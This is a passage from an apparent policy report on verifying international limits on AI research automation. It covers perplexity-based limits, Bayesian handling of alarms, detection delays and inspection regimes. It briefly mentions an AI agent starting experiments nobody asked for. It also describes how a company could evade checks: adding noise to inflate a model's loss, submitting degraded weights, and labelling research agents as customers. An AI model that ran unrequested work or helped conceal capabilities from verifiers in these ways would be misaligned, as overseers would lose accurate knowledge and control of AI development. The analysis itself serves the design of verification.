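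The agreement between ten and twelve doesn't independently confirm that AI caused the acceleration, because Cotra's calculation assumes it did. The answer also depends on how much experiments limit research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims about that limit, but that the limit could still take effect later. Davidson also thinks some of the speed-up came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, without any increase in research effort.

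### Testing the other explanations

A rival that sees faster progress has to consider several possible causes, and most of the evidence that would distinguish them is inside the company.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | Training runs grew faster than in earlier years | Progress also sped up between models trained with equal computation |
| Better data or human ideas | Dated notes in which people proposed the main changes | Agents proposed and tested most of the changes |
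| Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) | Heavy use of a competitor's model; similar quirks in both models | The company was already ahead of everyone it could copy |
| Tuning to benchmarks | Scores rise on well-known tests but not on new ones | Equal gains on tests that the company had never seen |
| Research automation | Gains follow the internal release of better agents and are smaller in teams without them | Agents took little part in the changes that mattered |

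Outsiders can test for benchmark tuning by writing new questions. They can also wait to see whether the fast pace lasts, as it should under automation, or was a single jump from a large training run or a lucky result. But waiting gives an automated company more time to get ahead.

The best test would be an experiment in which the company randomly chose some research teams to work without agents for a month, kept their computing budgets the same and compared their results with those of the other teams. An outage that stopped the agents but left the experiment cluster running would allow a less reliable comparison at less expense. Either would measure how much the agents contribute, though a company that wanted to understate their contribution could tell the teams without agents to work harder or choose easier problems.

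Public contests offer a small-scale alternative. In the NanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model as fast as possible, and everyone can see the successful entries. METR's *Notes* include a study that sorted the improvements into human and agent contributions. But the records leave out failed attempts, and a method that helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help a model thousands of times larger.

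### Automation without a visible jump

A steady pace of progress isn't good evidence that people are still doing the research. As the easy improvements run out, progress should slow unless research effort grows. If the pace would otherwise have halved, but agents doubled it, it would appear unchanged. A company could also replace half its researchers with agents and keep the same pace at lower cost.

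Tests can also miss real gains. If a model scores 98 per cent on a test, its successor can score at most two points higher, however much better it is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. The models that outsiders can test may also not be the company's best.

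### A limit on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a measure that all developers could share. He argues that most methods in AI draw on abilities that a model gains by learning to predict text, so progress in prediction is the best thing to track. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

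A perplexity limit addresses a weakness of limits on training computation. A company can stay below a FLOP limit and still build a better model by finding better methods, but those methods would lower the model's loss and bring it closer to a perplexity limit. A METR employee, speaking personally, called the idea "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Publishing the figures also had a downside for OpenAI, since they show competitors how far it has progressed.

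Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

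Kaplan warns that a limit would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. While waiting at the limit, companies could also look for better ways to train. Research agents could do that work without changing the loss of any existing model, and the company could use all their findings as soon as the limit changed.

### Could a rival check the number?

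For a single declared model, loss would be one of the easier claims to verify. The verifier could have it calculated in a sealed room or ask for a zero-knowledge proof. The two sides would first have to agree on the text on which to measure it. The best choice would be new writing from both countries, kept secret until the company had committed to its weights, because a model may have trained on a public text. OpenAI's own code would be unsuitable because OpenAI can't show it to a rival and it would differ from what other companies' models were trained on.

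Models also divide text into tokens differently, so loss per token is a misleading way to compare them. Suppose one model splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, for a total of 300. Another splits the same text into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.4, for a total of 280. The second model has a higher loss per token but predicts the text better. Dividing each total by the number of bytes gives losses of 0.30 and 0.28 per byte, which can be compared directly.

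Under a treaty, the company would also want its model to look worse than it is. It could replace a tenth of every prediction with random noise. That would multiply the probability of the correct token by about 0.9 and raise the loss by −ln 0.9, or roughly 0.1. At OpenAI's pace since February 2026, this would hide about eight months of progress.

A verifier could prevent this trick by running the weights with its own software. The company might then submit weights that it had deliberately made slightly worse, or a version saved before training finished. To catch that, inspectors would have to rerun some of the reinforcement learning that followed and confirm that the company's later models started from the weights it submitted. They would have no weights to test if the company had trained the model on undeclared chips.

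## Combining the evidence into a finding of compliance or breach

A verifier will rarely have proof that a state has broken an agreement. More often it will have a power reading that looks like training, an engineer whose story doesn't match the records, or a model that has improved suspiciously fast. Any of these could have an innocent cause. The verifier has to judge from all the evidence how likely a breach is, and whether that is likely enough to justify a question, an inspection or an attack.

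### What an alarm is worth

Suppose inspectors start out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that a state is cheating. Their method raises an alarm for 90 per cent of states that cheat and 5 per cent of states that comply. Among 1,000 states like this one, 50 would be cheating, and 45 of them would set off the alarm. So would 47.5 of the 950 honest states. After an alarm, the chance of a breach is therefore

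45 ÷ (45 + 47.5) = 49%.

The method sounds accurate, but an alarm is slightly more likely to be false than true because honest states are so much more common.

Now suppose the inspectors add a second method that is equally accurate and makes unrelated errors. Both methods would raise an alarm for 40.5 of the 50 cheats and for only about 2.4 of the honest states:

40.5 ÷ (40.5 + 2.4) = 94%.

If the second method raises no alarm, the chance of a breach falls to 9 per cent, which is still higher than the inspectors' initial estimate. Methods do give conflicting results in practice. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own tests suggested its Mythos models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

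The result also depends on how suspicious each government already was. After one alarm, a government that had put the chance of a breach at 1 per cent should raise it to 15 per cent, and one that had put it at 30 per cent should raise it to 89 per cent. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same evidence. A second, independent alarm would bring them closer, to 77 and 99 per cent. Rivals won't agree on how far to trust each other, but they could agree on each method's error rates by testing it together before the treaty starts.

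An honest state that goes through this check every month has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If the inspectors respond only when both methods raise an alarm, the chance drops to 3 per cent, but they catch 81 per cent of breaches instead of 90. A sensible compromise is to ask questions after one alarm and make accusations only when both methods have raised one.

### When two methods make the same mistake

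The 94 per cent figure is correct only if the two methods' errors are unrelated, and for many pairs of methods they are related. Running a large batch of test questions, for example, could produce readings that look like training on both a probe on a chip's power cable and a meter on the building's supply. The table shows how much such shared errors affect the figure if the methods still detect real breaches independently.

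| How often the second method repeats a false alarm from the first | Chance of a breach when both raise an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% of the time (unrelated errors) | 94% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 63% |

If the second method always gives the same result as the first, it adds nothing, and the chance stays at 49 per cent.

Shared blind spots are a bigger problem because a cheating state will look for them. Two methods that each miss 10 per cent of breaches would together miss only 1 per cent if their misses were unrelated. If they missed the same breaches, they would still miss 10 per cent. For example, a company that labels its research agents as customers could mislead both an inspector who reads its ledger and one who runs agreed queries on its logs.

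Inspectors should therefore choose methods that would be hard to defeat together with a single attack. Harack and colleagues suggest running two systems side by side, one based on the chips' own signed reports and the other on network taps, so that a stolen chip key would defeat only one of them. Baker and colleagues would publish some details of the methods so that outsiders can test them, and keep others secret so that a state can't prepare for everything.

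Methods based on people are useful here because they fail for different reasons than technical methods do. A state that wants to tamper with its chips needs engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might talk. Even a weak technical method can help if evading it means involving more people. For example, to hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater, a state might have to hire one of the few companies that have built an underwater data centre.

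### Covering every way to cheat

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four tasks: confirming that declared work is what the state says it is, confirming that this work follows the rules, finding undeclared work on declared chips, and finding undeclared chips. Each of their six layers is a set of similar methods that covers all four tasks. Three layers rely on people, and the other three rely on security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters.

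A cheating state has to evade the verifier at only one task, so it will choose the one at which the verifier is weakest. Suppose the verifier's chances of catching a breach are 95, 40, 90 and 60 per cent for the four tasks. Its overall chance is then 40 per cent, and raising the 95 to 99 would not change that. Adding an independent method that caught half of the breaches in the second task would raise the chance for that task from 40 to 70 per cent. The overall chance would rise only to 60 per cent, because the state would switch to hiding chips, which the fourth task is meant to detect.

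For AI research automation, the second task is often the weak one, because an approved model on declared chips can still do forbidden research. More inspectors reading records might help, but more power meters wouldn't.

A state could also cheat a little at each task. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting a stricter limit for each task, perhaps half of what would count as a serious breach overall.

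A finding of compliance therefore only sets an upper limit on how much cheating there could be. Suppose inspectors can account for 68 million of the 72 million chip-hours at the imaginary site with 100,000 chips. The missing 4 million are equivalent to about 5,600 chips running all month. That may be tolerable at one site, but the same gap at 20 sites would add up to about 111,000 chips, enough for a serious research programme.

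How small the limit must be is a political decision. Harack and colleagues imagine a perfect verification system that covers 80 per cent of a state's chips, and conclude that whether the other 20 per cent matters depends on why the parties wanted the agreement. They quote US secretary of state George Shultz, who told Congress in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Shultz was defending a missile treaty that he thought inspectors could verify well enough.

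### Time to detect and time to gain

A method that catches every breach is of little use if it catches them too late. In nuclear verification, the break-out time is roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon, and it helps determine how often inspectors must visit. The equivalent for AI research is how far ahead a cheating state could get before anyone noticed.

If automation speeds research up to *k* times its normal pace, the extra progress is (*k* − 1) times the delay in detecting it. The table applies this formula to three scenarios. The row on released models uses the earlier assumptions that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, that outsiders' estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, and that outsiders see each model three months late.

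| How the verifier finds out | Delay | Lead at 2 times normal pace | Lead at 3 times | Lead at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day of power readings | 1 day | 1 day | 2 days | 9 days |
| A challenge inspection with the notice periods of the Chemical Weapons Convention | 5 days from the inspectors' notice | 5 days | 10 days | 6 weeks |
| Monthly checks of records | Up to 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 9 months |
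| Tests of released models | 3.6 to 8.7 months, depending on the pace | 9 months | 12 months | 33 months |
| A report from an insider after a year | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 9 years |

At twice the normal pace of research, monthly checks would probably be enough. At ten times the normal pace, even a prompt challenge inspection would arrive after the state had gained six weeks. Testing released models would be far too slow at that pace, mainly because the company keeps its models secret for three months. If outsiders saw every model immediately, then in all three scenarios they would notice the lead when it reached about six months, because they would detect a faster project sooner.

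In a fourth scenario, the AI Futures Project is right that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so finding it a year late would do limited harm.

Harack and colleagues point out that the verifier wants to check quickly, while the inspected state may want to wait until its secrets are less valuable. They suggest starting with a long delay between a state handing over a fingerprint of its records and revealing the records, then shortening the delay as trust grows. This could help to get an agreement signed, but the delay would be longest in the agreement's first months, when cheating would be most rewarding.

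A state could also gain quickly by leaving the agreement openly. Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A for creating "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that the rules keep away from the most dangerous research. If the agreement collapsed, companies could switch those chips to research almost at once. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* accepts that a version of the plan could avoid this by limiting mainly the number of chips, which would also be easier to enforce.

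### From a signal to a finding

Suppose the imaginary site shows the suspicious night-time pattern described earlier, with busy inference chips and extra traffic to the experiment cluster. If this signal is as reliable as the method in the first example, the chance of a breach is now 49 per cent.

The first step after finding an anomaly is to ask the operator about it. The operator might reply that a customer was running a large overnight job. Baker and colleagues cite earlier arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides to handle such questions. A commission that meets regularly can raise a small anomaly without causing a diplomatic incident.

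Next, the verifier asks for extra records, such as the customer's invoice and the fingerprinted sessions. Suppose an honest company could produce matching records 90 per cent of the time, and a cheating company could fake them 20 per cent of the time. If the records match, the chance of a breach falls from 49 to 17 per cent. If the company can't produce matching records, the chance rises to 88 per cent. A request for records can therefore be as informative as another expensive sensor.

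If doubts remain, the verifier can sample more sessions, interview more staff or make a challenge inspection. Baker and colleagues would also let it use more intrusive methods than usual. The sealed room could release more than a yes or no, and more people could read the company's files, starting with employees who already know the secrets. As a last resort, the verifier's own inspectors would read the code. A state's refusal can itself count as a breach under the agreement.

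In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the state switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, shutting down the imaginary site would cost about $4.8 million a day in lost computing alone. That is expensive, but the operator can switch the chips back on if the alarm turns out to be false.

Finding forbidden research doesn't establish who is responsible. A clerk may have mislabelled a job, an AI agent may have started experiments that nobody asked for, a company may have cheated without its government's knowledge, or the government may have ordered the work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations on their own territory, which they should normally discover before a foreign inspector does. A government that stays silent then looks complicit. The timing of the report matters because a guilty government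 could blame a company once inspectors had arrived.

The response should depend on the kind of breach. A mislabelled job might call for a correction and closer checks, while a secret government programme could lead to sanctions, export controls or the other side leaving the agreement. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for suspected breaches that nobody can quite prove. Without these, a state could cheat through a series of small incidents, each with a plausible excuse. If ten unrelated incidents each had a 49 per cent chance of being a breach, at least one almost certainly was, even though none would support an accusation by itself.

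### How sure a state should be before it uses force

Acting on an alarm is worthwhile if the expected benefit of stopping a real breach is greater than the expected harm of punishing an innocent state. If *B* is the benefit, *H* is the harm and *p* is the chance of a breach, a state should act only if

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*).

Sending a question does almost no harm. If the harm of a needless question (*H*) is a hundredth of the benefit of a justified one (*B*), a 1 per cent chance of a breach is enough to justify asking. A wrongful attack on a data centre might start a war. If it would do 20 times as much harm as a justified attack would prevent, the attacker needs to be more than 95 per cent sure of a breach. Two independent alarms, which raise the probability of a breach to 94 per cent, would fall just short.

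At 94 per cent, about one attack in 18 would hit a state that had kept its promises. If the two methods shared half of their false alarms, more than one attack in three would.

A state that relies on the threat of sabotage is also likely to have worse evidence than a treaty inspector. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, it may be working from secret intelligence, and asking the other side for an explanation could expose its sources. If so, it would have to skip the steps that most often clear up a false alarm.

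*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the warning signs of dangerous AI progress to a nuclear alert that depends on a panel of quarrelsome experts agreeing that a launch might have happened. Deterrence is much less stable if neither side can predict what the experts will conclude.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky because, at ten times the normal pace of research, a cheating state would gain another nine weeks' lead with each week of investigation. A temporary shutdown is the best response because it stops work at declared sites while the investigation continues. It wouldn't stop work at a hidden site, where the pressure to use force would be greatest and the evidence probably weakest.

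### Four regimes compared

States could choose among several levels of verification. The table compares four of them for a limit on AI research automation.

| Regime | Intrusiveness | Cost | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence only | No agreed access | Mostly existing agencies' budgets | Now | What agents do inside known sites; evidence that a state can't show to others |
| Inspections with existing tools | Visits, interviews and selected records | Mainly inspectors' time | Could start fairly quickly | Missing or mislabelled records; undeclared chips |
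| Retrofitted monitoring | Devices on cables and power lines; sealed rooms | Billions of dollars at first, then up to 1% of each new data centre | One to five years | Research agents that pass for customers; undeclared chips |
| Full research transparency | Outsiders read nearly all research | The cost of monitoring, plus companies' trade secrets | Needs monitoring and a far-reaching political deal | Private customer sites; undeclared chips |

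Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't reliably verify rules on AI development through intelligence gathering alone. In July 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, even if they cooperated, but could after five years of serious effort. Verification equipment outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several years, since manufacturers would have to design them and companies would have to replace existing chips.

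Supporters of Plan A are more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to organisations working on the technology, expects it to be ready in one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. That would be $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site, in line with Cankaya's separate estimate for network taps.

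Manufacturing could still be a bottleneck. Baker and colleagues warn that the most precise monitoring might need a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices worldwide. With one device per rack of 72 chips, the imaginary site would need about 1,400 devices instead of 100,000, but the measurements would be less exact.

Current budgets are much smaller. The Institute for Progress asks Congress for at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI standards centre, which would help lead the development of verification tools alongside its other work.

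Full transparency would make many disputes easier to settle. The parties wouldn't have to define every forbidden method in advance, because outsiders could read the research and object to whatever worried them. Researchers at competing companies would be especially good at this, since they would understand the work and want to catch a rival cheating, but they could also use everything they read.

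Inspections and monitoring work better together than alone. Monitoring can show that a company's records account for its computing, and inspectors can read those records to find out whether the computing went to AI research.

### Who decides what the evidence means?

The most common complaint about Plan A is about what happens after the evidence is collected. Under the plan, the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose their own by doing so. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes this threat in detail but has no procedure for settling disagreements before anyone carries it out. It argues that governments sign agreements largely to avoid having presidents bargain over disputes, as they do over continual learning in the plan's story.

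It adds that a state might use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain from destroying both countries' chips.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that openness plus mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present situation. That may be true, but a government may still want to know the procedure before it signs. Negotiators can't predict every dangerous method, but they could agree on how quickly a state must answer a question, who examines the evidence and what happens if the state refuses an inspection.

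Clear procedures wouldn't stop leaders from explaining evidence away. The AI Futures Project's list of ways its plan could fail includes cases in which the monitoring works but people ignore what it finds. For example, regulators might defer to the companies they oversee, or officials might approve a risky project because they want it to succeed. American officials made the opposite mistake when they believed the informant Curveball's false stories about Iraq.

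Making some responses automatic would leave less room for wishful thinking. A missing record could trigger an inspection without either side having to accuse the other of cheating. More drastic responses should still require a human decision, preferably after experts from a third country have examined the same evidence.

### What verification gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the openness needed to verify an agreement can also make a state less secure. A visit to a missile base might confirm the number of missiles but also show an enemy how to attack them. If a state can't prove its compliance without revealing too much, there may be no agreement both sides would accept, even if both would prefer to disarm.

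Harack and colleagues give two examples of the fear of exposing secrets hindering verification. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because effective inspections could expose the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

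How serious the problem is depends on what a rival would learn beyond the answer to its question, and on how much it already knows. A list of large data centres reveals little if satellites have already photographed them. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Governments can also keep AI chips away from secret weapons sites, so that inspectors have no reason to go there.

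Military AI is harder to open to inspection. Harack and colleagues describe a speculative solution in which both sides inspect and seal a shipping container full of chips, and the owner then moves it to a secret location. The container keeps sending signed reports, and if contact is lost for too long, the owner has to bring it back for another inspection. A rival could set off small earthquakes and work out the container's position from when its sensors registered them, so the designers would have to make the sensor readings less precise.

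In AI research, the conflict between openness and security would get worse as an investigation went on. If an inspection in a sealed room produced only the one-word answer "unclear", every further step would reveal more about the inspected state's work. A state worried about espionage might therefore refuse to continue while the evidence was still ambiguous, which could make an honest state look guilty.

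### Could the tools arrive too late?

If a complete monitoring system took five years from the date of Harack and colleagues' estimate, it would be ready in the middle of 2030. The Institute for Progress cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that point to full automation of AI research by 2028. It also cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032. If full automation came in 2028, the monitoring system would be about two years late.

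States could shorten the wait by starting with whistleblower programmes and interviews, then adding devices outside the chips. Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the devices, then having intelligence agencies or other top experts try to defeat them, before manufacturing them in large numbers. A government that skipped the expert testing to save time might install thousands of devices that its rival already knew how to fool.

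Companies could also start preserving evidence before anyone is ready to examine it. If they began sending fingerprints of their logs to each other's governments in 2027, inspectors could still check those logs in 2030 and prove if a company had altered them. By then, however, a state that had cheated by advancing at twice the normal pace would be three years ahead.
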